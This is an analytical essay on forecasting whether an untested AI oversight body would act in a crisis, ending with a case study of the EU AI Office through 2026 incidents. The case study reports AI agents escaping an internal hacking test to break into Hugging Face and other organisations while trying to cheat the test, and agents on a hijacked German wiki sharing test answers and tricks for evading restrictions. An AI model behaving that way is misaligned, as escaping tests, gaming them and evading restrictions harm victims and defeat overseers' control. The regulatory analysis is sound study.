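Audits, stress tests and exercises produce separate findings, such as a missing power or an unrepaired fault. A minister deciding how far to rely on the example network also needs an overall probability that it would meet its pass standard in a hard case. Forecasters have methods for estimating such probabilities, and psychologists have measured how well some of them work.

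### Questions with a definite answer

Nobody can score an answer to "Would the network work in a crisis?", because after almost any crisis its supporters and critics could both claim to have been right. Forecasters need a question that resolves, meaning that by a known date someone can answer it yes or no from agreed evidence. For a regulator with powers like the EU's, two such questions might be:

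1. If, before 2030, a company reports that a developer's AI agent broke into its systems and the developer refuses to hand over the logs, will the regulator issue a binding order for the logs, or against the model, within 30 days of the report?
2. If the regulator issues the order, will it still be in force 90 days after the report?

The example network can't order anything, so a published warning would replace the order. Thirty days is slightly longer than the 21 days in the regulator's pass standard, so that a dispute about which day was Day 0 is less likely to decide the answer.

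A badly worded forecasting question can measure the wrong thing. Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* lets people bet on whether European authorities will act against a leading AI developer in 2026. It stood at 63% in May. But a formal information request is enough for a "yes", and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that the European Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The 63% was therefore largely a forecast of routine work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* distinguishes between information requests, model evaluations and fines, which have separate legal bases. A question should therefore name the exact action it is about.

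A forecasting question should also name the source that will settle it. Mills dates the requests to 1 September, while Mätzler dates the first batch to 24 August. They may be describing different letters, but a question with a deadline of 31 August could have resolved either way, depending on which account was used.

Some real questions are much more specific. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) was about whether the Commission would formally classify a model as posing systemic risk by the end of that year. In November, 85 forecasters put the chance at 35%. *Will the EU impose a DMA fine in Q4 2025?* (skmmcj, 2025) covered only fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act in one three-month period.

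The institution being judged shouldn't decide whether the condition has been met. A regulator that decides what qualifies as an incident could avoid the question by never declaring one. There should also be a matching question about a harmless alarm, as in the pass standard.

### When the condition never occurs

Both of the regulator's questions are conditional. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains that forecasters give one probability assuming the condition occurs and another assuming it doesn't, and that the site scores only the one that matches what happened. If no developer refuses to hand over its logs before 2030, nobody will learn whether the forecast about the order was any good.

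This is likely to happen often. If the chance of such a case is 10% a year, the chance of at least one in three years is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question if they expect a 73% chance that their answers will never be scored. One solution is to ask the same question about 12 similar bodies, which would produce about three scored answers on average.

Leaving out the condition would make the result misleading. Suppose the example network has an even chance of performing in a hard case. The probability that it both faces one within three years and performs is about 14%. A newspaper might report that forecasters had no confidence in the network, although most of their doubt was about whether a hard case would occur.

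### A starting probability from comparable bodies

The calculations for the example network have mostly started from 50% for convenience. A better starting figure can come from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose the judge finds 14 institutions that each had a clean routine record before facing a hard case, and that five of them met a standard like the network's. The 14 have to be a fair sample, chosen for the danger they faced and not for how they responded.

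Five out of 14 is about 36%. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(5 + 1) ÷ (14 + 2) = 37.5%

Laplace's rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before seeing any cases. It makes little difference here, but it matters when there are few cases. If a judge found only three comparable bodies and all had failed, the raw success rate would be 0%, which implies that the network couldn't succeed. Laplace's rule gives a more sensible 20%.

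The judge then adds what is known about the network itself. Suppose it did well in a design audit, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, and in an exercise, with a ratio of 1.5. The ratios are modest because many of the 14 bodies presumably had good laws and held good exercises too. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.60 to 1, so:

after the audit: 0.60 × 1.3 = 0.78, or 44%  
after the audit and the exercise: 0.78 × 1.5 = 1.17, or 54%

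Multiplying both ratios assumes that the exercise revealed something the audit had not. But suppose the network did well in both because a good lawyer had written clear rules about who signs a warning. The auditor gave it credit for the rules, and in the exercise the chair simply followed them. If the audit and the exercise measure the same thing, the judge should count only the larger ratio:

0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90, or 47%

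The right figure is probably between 47% and 54%. The judge can narrow this range by estimating how often strong and weak bodies that had already passed the audit would do well in the exercise. If 60% of the strong ones and 50% of the weak ones would do well, the exercise adds a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the estimate is 48%.

The network's 24 successful rounds don't raise the 37.5% figure, which is already the success rate for bodies with clean routine records. Every body in the reference class had such a record, including the nine that failed. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.63 calculated earlier would count the rounds twice and raise the estimate from 54% to 66%. The rounds could count as separate evidence only if some of the 14 bodies had worse routine records and had also done worse in their hard cases. The estimate could still rise if the network's record included something most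 of the 14 bodies' records lacked, such as a report that embarrassed a sponsor.

### Why one outcome is a poor test

Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). Suppose one forecaster gives the example network a 54% chance of performing and another gives it 75%.

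| Forecast | Score if the network performs | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | (1 − 0.54)² ≈ 0.21 | (0 − 0.54)² ≈ 0.29 |
| 75% | (1 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.06 | (0 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.56 |

If the network performs, the 75% forecast will score much better than the 54% forecast, even if the true chance was exactly 54%. The overconfident forecaster would therefore get the better score 54% of the time. Over many such questions, the scores would average about 0.25 for the 54% forecast and 0.29 for the 75% forecast. This gap of 0.04 is much smaller than the 0.50 difference that a single outcome makes to the overconfident forecaster's score.

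The forecaster with the correct probability would need about 60 independent questions of this kind to have a 95% chance of being ahead, which would take 600 years at one hard case a decade. After a single success, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should give the 75% forecaster only a 58% chance of being the right one. A minister who promotes an adviser for correctly predicting one crisis is therefore mostly rewarding luck.

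### What the forecasting tournaments found

Researchers have avoided this problem by asking thousands of people about hundreds of events. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament between five university teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran as part of the tournament. Over two years, participants gave probabilities for 199 events, and the average question was open for 102 days.

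In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams. Training in probability took about 45 minutes and included advice to start from a reference class. People who received it were more accurate in both years, and teams did better than people working alone. Because the assignment was random, the improvement from training is unlikely to be due to cleverer people choosing to take it.

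The researchers then put the 60 most accurate people, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. The table shows average scores from the second year. These scores are half the published figures because the researchers used a version of the Brier score that gives results twice as high.

| When people made the forecast | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
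| First week of a question | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Last week | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The superforecasters did far better throughout, although the experiment can't fully separate their skill from the benefit of working together. In the first week, untrained people did little better than someone who always answered 50%. Everyone became much more accurate as the deadline approached and the news made the answer clearer. A minister has to decide whether to rely on an oversight body years before it faces a hard case, when even good forecasters have the least information.

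*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. Forecasters' accuracy was fairly consistent over time, so it was not just luck. The best forecasters were more open-minded, knew more about politics and revised their estimates more often. Knowledge of procedure can matter a lot. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Headlines reported majority support, but someone familiar with the UN would have known how easily powerful members could delay a vote. Forecasters assessing the example network similarly need to know that one member can block a warning.

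Later research on AI is less encouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated how likely AI systems were to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, but AI systems did reach that standard (Forecasting Research Institute 2025).

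*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar error in an experiment between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated at first how fast AI would improve on several tests. By the second year, the researchers had corrected much of this error, but the superforecasters had not. People who are good at predicting governments may therefore underestimate how soon a serious AI incident will occur, even if they judge the regulator's response well.

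### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on many short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on a benchmark called ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. In late 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

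Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

Metaculus avoids this weakness by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time and hiding the people's answers. In spring 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37, so the 99 shared questions were too few to show which team was better. In the summer round the human lead shrank to 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four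 of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

A ministry could therefore use AI forecasters to update its estimates every week at low cost. It should choose a few good ones, because a team of all 274 AI systems in the summer round trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

Questions about the example network might be harder for these systems than the benchmark questions were, because no prediction market exists for the network. On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did worse than if they had copied that price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50. The best AI forecasters may do better than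 these baseline models because they also search for information and combine several models.

It is also hard to test an AI forecaster on past events. A model asked in 2026 whether the FAA would ground the 737 MAX in 2018 has probably read what happened, so a correct answer is little evidence that it can forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, gives this as one reason to doubt claims of superhuman accuracy based on questions that have already resolved.

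Only some of this research concerns how institutions behave.

| Evidence | What people or AI systems forecast | Relevance to an untested oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment tournaments | Political, economic and military events | Some, because the questions included votes and government decisions |
| 2022 tournament on long-term risks | AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics | More about the chance of an incident than the response |
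| ForecastBench | Data series and prediction-market questions | Little direct evidence about regulators |
| Metaculus contests | Short-term events in politics, law, business and other fields | Some, but mostly ordinary events |
| *Financial Times* test | Interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve | Directly about an institution, but one making scheduled decisions |

According to Good Judgment's account of the *Financial Times* test, the AI system did only about as well as the financial markets. Good Judgment also says that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, while markets wrongly concluded that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters' result is mildly encouraging because they were predicting an institution under stress. But the Federal Reserve has set interest rates at regular meetings for decades.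 Forecasters have no comparable record of predicting a regulator's first confrontation with a powerful company, because such events are too rare.

### Practising on nearer questions

A forecaster can still build a track record on shorter-term questions about the same institution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends this approach for distant AI milestones, using questions that resolve in six to 24 months. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes a small version that a ministry could copy, in which trainee public health specialists in England gave probabilities for 17 events, including policy decisions, up to three months ahead.

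| Question for the coming year | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Will the network publish its next joint report on the date it announced? | Routine competence |
| Will it fill both vacant evaluator posts by 30 June? | Routine competence, and its sponsors' support |
| If a developer delivers a model late, will the network say so publicly within 14 days? | Willingness to offend a developer |
| Will it publish a report in which a member disagrees with the conclusion? | Willingness to disagree in public |
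| Will its members abolish the rule that lets one of them block a warning? | The sponsors' support in a hard case |

Easy questions can dominate a forecaster's score. If the network is well organised, someone who gives every routine deadline a 99% chance of being met will score almost perfectly without knowing anything about how its chair would respond to a threat. The ministry should report the scores for routine and contested questions separately. It should also compare each forecaster with a simple rule, such as assuming that the network will do what it did last year, because a forecaster who can't beat that rule adds nothing to what everyone already knew from the network's record.

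Contested questions are scarce, but the ministry can pool them across similar bodies. If 12 bodies each face three a year, there will be 36 a year, and 60 in less than two years. Forecasts on these questions would begin to show which forecasters understand the bodies. The ministry would still be assuming that people who can predict small disputes can also predict a hard case.

### New situations and small numbers

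A minister who declines to estimate the probability that the network will work still has to decide whether to rely on it, and that decision will imply an estimate. Given the surprise at the mathematical olympiad, it is reasonable to worry that the first serious AI emergency will be unlike anything in the reference class, which would make the class's success rate irrelevant. But much of the situation would be familiar, since officials have long faced threats of litigation and nervous ministers.

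The judge can include the doubt in the forecast. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the hard case will be of an entirely new kind, and the network would then have only a 20% chance of performing:

0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 47%

This is a noticeable reduction, but it doesn't make the other evidence worthless.

Small reference classes are a more serious problem. On the assumption behind Laplace's rule, five successes in 14 are compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 62%. Combining each end of that range with the audit and the exercise would give the network a chance of success between 28% and 76%. The estimate also depends on which class the judge chooses. Laplace's rule would give 33% if the judge counted only international networks and found one success in four, but 67% if the judge counted only bodies founded by statute and found three in four. The judge should publish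 the list of bodies and the reasons for including each one, so that critics can recalculate the figure with their own list.

The estimate is more stable than this range suggests, because each new case changes it only slightly. A failure by a fifteenth body would lower the network's probability from 54% to 52%, and a success would raise it to 58%.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If the ministry announces that the network has a 54% chance of performing well, the network's chair might use the figure to persuade members to give up their veto, and the network might then perform well as a result. But a developer might see the 46% chance of failure and decide that it is worth refusing access.

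The ministry can partly solve this by publishing the faults that lowered the estimate, so that the network can fix them, and leaving the probability itself with an auditor in a dated, sealed file. The forecast should also state the conditions it assumes, such as 40 staff and a veto for every member. If these change, the old forecast no longer describes the network, though it isn't wrong, and the forecasters should make a new one.

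Officials can also act just to meet the forecasting question's criteria. A regulator that wanted to improve its rating might issue an order on Day 29 for a few unimportant documents. Specifying that the order must cover the logs or the model itself makes this harder.

Conditional questions can mislead ministers who want to know what to change. Suppose forecasters give the network a 65% chance if its budget grows next year and 45% if it doesn't. Some or all of that 20-point difference may arise because governments that increase the budget are the ones that would have supported the network in a dispute anyway. To estimate the effect of the money, forecasters would need to compare bodies whose budgets changed for reasons unrelated to government support.

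### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 54% doesn't tell a minister whether to trust the network. That depends on what would happen if it failed and on what a backup would cost. Suppose the ministry could keep a small team of its own, with the authority to publish a warning if the network doesn't. The team would cost €2 million a year. If the network failed in a hard case, the team would prevent €60 million of damage on average. The chance of a hard case is 10% a year. The average yearly saving is then:

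chance of a hard case × chance that the network fails × damage prevented  
0.10 × 0.46 × €60 million ≈ €2.8 million

The backup is worth paying for. The table shows how the answer changes with the estimate.

| Probability that the network performs | Average yearly saving from the backup | Worth €2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (audit and exercise measure the same thing) | €3.2 million | Yes |
| 54% (they measure different things) | €2.8 million | Yes |
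| 66% (routine record counted twice) | €2.0 million | Barely |
| 75% (the more optimistic forecaster) | €1.5 million | No |

The ministry would abolish the backup team only if the estimate were above about 67%, so it doesn't have to settle whether the right figure is 47% or 54%. But counting the routine record twice would raise the estimate almost to that threshold.

The chance of a hard case matters as much as the quality of the network. If that chance is 5% a year, the backup would save only €1.4 million on average and not be worth the money. At 20%, it would save €5.5 million. Because forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, the ministry should check whether it would make the same decision if the chance were higher. It might also keep the backup even if the average saving is slightly below the cost, as people insure their houses against fire although the premiums exceed the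 average loss.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the network. If the network fails in 46% of hard cases and the ministry's team fails in 50%, and the failures are independent, both fail in 23%. If the same minister could silence both, both might fail in as many as 46%. A team that reports to a different minister, or to Parliament, would be more useful than a larger team under the same minister.

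The ministry can also rely on the network for some tasks and not others. The 24 joint rounds are good evidence that it can test a model, so the ministry could safely use its measurements. A law allowing developers to release a model unless the network objects within 12 days would be much riskier, because a network that couldn't reach a decision would in effect approve every release. If developers had to wait for written approval, the same weakness would cause delays, which are harmful but easier to reverse than a release.

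The ministry should decide in advance when to reassess. A yearly review is sensible, but an immediate one is justified if the network's chair leaves, its voting rules change, faults found in an exercise are retested, or a similar body faces a hard case. A partial test of the network itself would be especially informative. If the network handled one well, the ratio of 2.67 used earlier would raise its probability of performing from 54% to 76%, and the ministry could consider closing its backup team. If it handled one badly, the probability would fall to 25%, and the ministry should give the main responsibility for warnings to someone else.

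## Judging the EU AI Office before and after its first incidents

The EU AI Office is a good body for trying these methods because it gained its main powers during a run of incidents. An assessor can first judge it as of 1 August 2026, the day before it could enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and then revise the estimate after each event. To limit hindsight, the first estimate should use only facts that were public on that date. It should also leave out the Office's handling of the July break-ins, which counts afterwards as the first partial test.

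The standard for the Office is the one set earlier for a regulator with EU-type powers when a developer refuses to hand over its logs. The Office must sign an access order by Day 12, bar the model on Day 21 if it still doesn't have access, and hold firm until Day 90.

### The Office on 1 August 2026

The Office's legal powers would easily pass a design audit, but nobody had used any of them. Besides ordering access and restricting a model, the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). It can also fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

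The staff figures need more care. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (TechTimes, 2026) lists about 145 in the whole Office, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. McNeil reported that the Office was adding another 38 people, but the TechTimes article describes these posts as proposed and dependent on the EU's 2027 budget.

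If routine work occupies 60% of the 36 evaluators, as in the example network, 14 are free for incidents. An incident in which the developer refuses access needs 12, so the unit could just manage one. Two ordinary incidents at once would need 16, two more than are free. Such an overlap is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their July incidents nine days apart.

The Office also depended on developers to tell it what happened inside their laboratories. It had only just opened its whistleblower tool, and national regulators could offer little help. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for AI supervision, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

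Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, calls the AI Office's supervision before August "very cooperative". The closest it came to a dispute was over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Sharecast News (2026). Anthropic had met with the Commission four or five times about Mythos, but The Decoder reported that the talks were not far enough along for officials even to speculate about access.

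The Office had no power to compel Anthropic at the time, so this is little evidence of how firm it would be. But according to IAPP, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. Anyone judging the Office later can check whether the Commission kept that commitment.

There is no public record of the Office rehearsing a confrontation.

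The AI Office's independence is also doubtful because it is part of the Commission, which promotes European AI companies and negotiates with the United States. The Commission's fines on technology companies had already irritated President Trump. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar problem with independence.

The table turns this into an estimate for each step. Each percentage assumes that the Office has completed the steps before it on time.

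| Step | Main evidence on 1 August | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The victim announces the break-in, so the Office can hardly miss it | 95% |
| Assess | 36 evaluators and a panel of 60 outside experts, but no logs | 80% |
| Decide by Day 12 | No earlier order, and political reasons to wait | 40% |
| Act by Day 21 | Clear but untried powers, and several offices to consult | 60% |
| Hold until Day 90 | An appeal doesn't suspend a measure automatically, but the American government may object | 80% |

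0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.15

The 15% chance is low mostly because the standard allows only 21 days, while the Commission took 16 weeks in the Broadcom case. With 60 days, the estimates for deciding and acting might rise to 65% and 85%, which would raise the overall chance to about 34%. As a rough check, only one of the five regulators compared earlier held firm, which gives 29% by Laplace's rule. That sample overrepresents failures, but most of those regulators also had more time.

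### How the Office learned of the July break-ins

In early July, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and spent about four days inside the systems of Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,600 automated actions. They were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

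Accounts differ on how European officials found out. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

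The officials are more likely to be right about the Office, because they were describing messages they had received themselves. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which Euractiv published in September, also says that OpenAI reported this incident to the Office. Benifei may have been describing how Parliament found out. But "before it became public" could mean two weeks or two hours, and the Commission has not published the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline in the Code of Practice, which the company has signed.

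At the noticing step, this event tested the companies more than the Office, since a weak body would also have received the message. Anthropic's incidents show how little the Office could have found by itself. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, six of which had gone wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the estimate stays at 15%.

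### The first requests, and how many there were

The Office first used its new powers on 24 August, 22 days after they took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, supports Mätzler's date. It is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, who said the Commission had made its first requests that week.

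The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies and questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. The safety questions covered how developers protected models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen said that some providers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Euractiv had the figure of more than 30 on 26 August, so the Commission must have sent the first requests before 1 September, the date Mills gives.

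The requests were also milder than some headlines implied. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies are legally required to answer, but Euractiv explains that the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

Sending the requests tested the steps of deciding and acting, though only in their easiest form. The whole industry was waiting to see what the Office would do first, so a weak body would probably have sent something similar. A weak body might have asked only about copyright, where the missing documents were easy to spot. Suppose 90% of strong bodies and 75% of weak ones would have sent requests like these within a month. The ratio is then 1.2, so the estimate rises to 17%.

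### A German wiki and a software registry

In early September it emerged that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers. According to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), the agents left about 18,000 messages on the site, swapping answers to test questions and tricks for getting round their restrictions. On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report and warned that such reports were "not just a tick-box". However, the Commission would not say when it had received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

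Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation is better evidence because several outlets reported it, but they all relied on the same spokesperson. The Commission could settle this by publishing the date of the report and the article of the Act under which OpenAI filed it.

OpenAI may not have had to file a serious incident report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reviews the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not easily fit any of these. Companies can report doubtful cases without much risk because, under the Code of Practice, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

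The wiki case resembles the harmless scenario in the pass standard. It tested noticing and assessment, but the public saw almost nothing of how the Office assessed it. A weak body would also have confirmed that it had received a report and was looking into it, so the ratio is again about 1.

The incident at RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download Ruby software, is a more useful test. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

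Outsiders noticed the RubyGems incident, four months late. The Office then had to assess whether OpenAI should have reported it and decide what to do. A strong body would have given OpenAI a short deadline to explain itself, or announced that the incident fell below the threshold and given its reasons. The Office could also have used the Code of Practice, under which signatories should take account of near misses as well as serious incidents, to ask whether OpenAI had recorded RubyGems as a near miss. Hennis points out that near misses appear in three of the Code's measures but nowhere in the Act.

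In September, the public saw the Office only confirm the facts to a journalist and say that it was in contact with OpenAI, which a weak body would also have done. The Office deserves some credit for openly confirming a fact that embarrassed OpenAI. It may also have followed up privately, so its public silence is only slight evidence of weakness. If 60% of strong bodies and 75% of weak ones would have looked like this from outside, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, and the estimated probability that the Office is strong falls to 14%.

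### The October requests

On 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time as companies that had received requests, along with several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Five days later, Euronews reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the Office sent formal requests after judging these documents insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report and compares it with two speeches by Virkkunen that the Commission published.

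The speeches don't make clear which requests she meant. On 14 October she listed security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, the same three subjects as in August, so she may have been describing the August letters. But the Commission also asked separate questions about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the break-ins to October.

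So there were at least two rounds, one in August to many companies and another in the autumn about the incidents. The Commission has not published the exact date of the second.

Rejecting the voluntary documents was the most encouraging thing the Office did all year. Officials had to read them closely enough to see what was missing, then tell two powerful companies that their cooperation was not good enough. A weak body would more likely have thanked both companies and called the talks productive. If 80% of strong bodies and 40% of weak ones would have rejected the documents, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of the Office being strong.

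The delay, however, counts against the Office. Even if the requests went out at the start of October, the Office had already held its powers for two months, and the pass standard allows 13 days to serve an access order. The Office had some excuse, because nobody was refusing to talk and neither company's agents were still inside the victims' systems. But a body able to bar a model on Day 21 would usually have used its first batch of letters to ask specific questions about the largest known incident. If 30% of strong bodies and 50% of weak ones would have taken this long, the ratio is 0.6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.2, which brings the estimate back to 17%.

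### Where the estimate stands in December

Several headlines in October announced that an investigation had begun, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This was true in the ordinary sense that the Office was gathering facts, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which are a separate legal step. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

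The spokesperson's statement also suggests the Commission had not ordered access to either company's models in this matter. In the spring, it had promised to obtain access to Mythos if necessary. Someone should now ask the Office whether it decided it didn't need access and, if so, who decided and when.

By 6 December the Office had held its powers for 126 days without opening proceedings. This is mildly discouraging, but the reported preparations partly offset it. A weak body would be less likely to prepare a case, although it might leak a story about preparing one to look tough. If 45% of strong bodies and 55% of weak ones would be in this position, the likelihood ratio of strong to weak is about 0.8.

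| Event | Steps tested | What a weak body would probably have done | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July break-ins | Notice | Received the companies' messages | 1.0 | 15% |
| August requests | Decide, act (mildest form) | Sent similar letters, perhaps only on copyright | 1.2 | 17% |
| Report on the German wiki | Notice, assess | Confirmed receipt | 1.0 | 17% |
| RubyGems, unreported | Notice, assess, decide | Said it was in contact with OpenAI | 0.8 | 14% |
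| October requests | Assess, decide | Accepted the voluntary documents | 1.2 | 17% |
| No proceedings by 6 December | Decide | Continued the dialogue | 0.8 | 14% |

After five months of incidents, the estimate has moved by one percentage point. The incidents were serious, but they hardly tested the Office where it is most likely to fail. Both companies answered its questions, so it never had to enforce an order against a company that refused, and nothing tested whether it would back down.

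People who know the Office better may choose other ratios. A supporter could argue that the slow pace was sensible when there was no emergency, and that RubyGems fell below the reporting threshold. Setting those ratios and the last one to 1 raises the final estimate to 30%. A critic could argue that any regulator would have rejected thin documents amid so much publicity. Setting only that ratio to 1 lowers the final estimate to 8%. They disagree mainly about how to interpret the October requests, so the most useful evidence would be the Office's file, showing when officials first read the voluntary documents and how long it then took to get the next step signed.

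Events in the next few months could change the estimate more. If 80% of strong bodies and 50% of weak ones would open proceedings by the end of January, opening them by then would raise the estimate to about 21%. A binding order that was still in force after 90 days despite a developer's resistance would be far stronger evidence. If a strong body were six times as likely as a weak one to achieve this, the estimate would rise to 50%.

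Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers want the Office to go further. In an open letter described by Uuk, they ask for the full range of measures, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. This would strengthen the assessment step, which would be much harder if a developer refused access.

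### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Both companies' models escaped during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin therefore argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory that had to satisfy a regulator before every internal experiment would probably run fewer experiments, including those that measure how dangerous a model is. The AI Act is also mainly a law about products, and legislators could have chosen to extend it to laboratories.

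The most important of the three arguments on the other side is that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Office would be checking whether a company that sells powerful models in Europe had managed the risks of building them, rather than regulating the experiment itself.

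The developers can reply, with good reason, that they arguably have no duties under the Act for a research model they never offer to anyone. The duty in Article 55 falls on the provider of a particular model, and a company becomes a provider by putting that model on the market.

The strength of the Office's case may therefore depend largely on which model escaped. The exemption covers only testing done before a model reaches the market, so it would not obviously protect a company testing a model already on sale in Europe. OpenAI's test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, and a more capable unreleased model. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The Office's case would be much weaker for the unreleased models, which may also be the most dangerous.

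The third argument is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act on real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory to collect data. Neither company intended its test to leave the laboratory, so this argument is probably the weakest.

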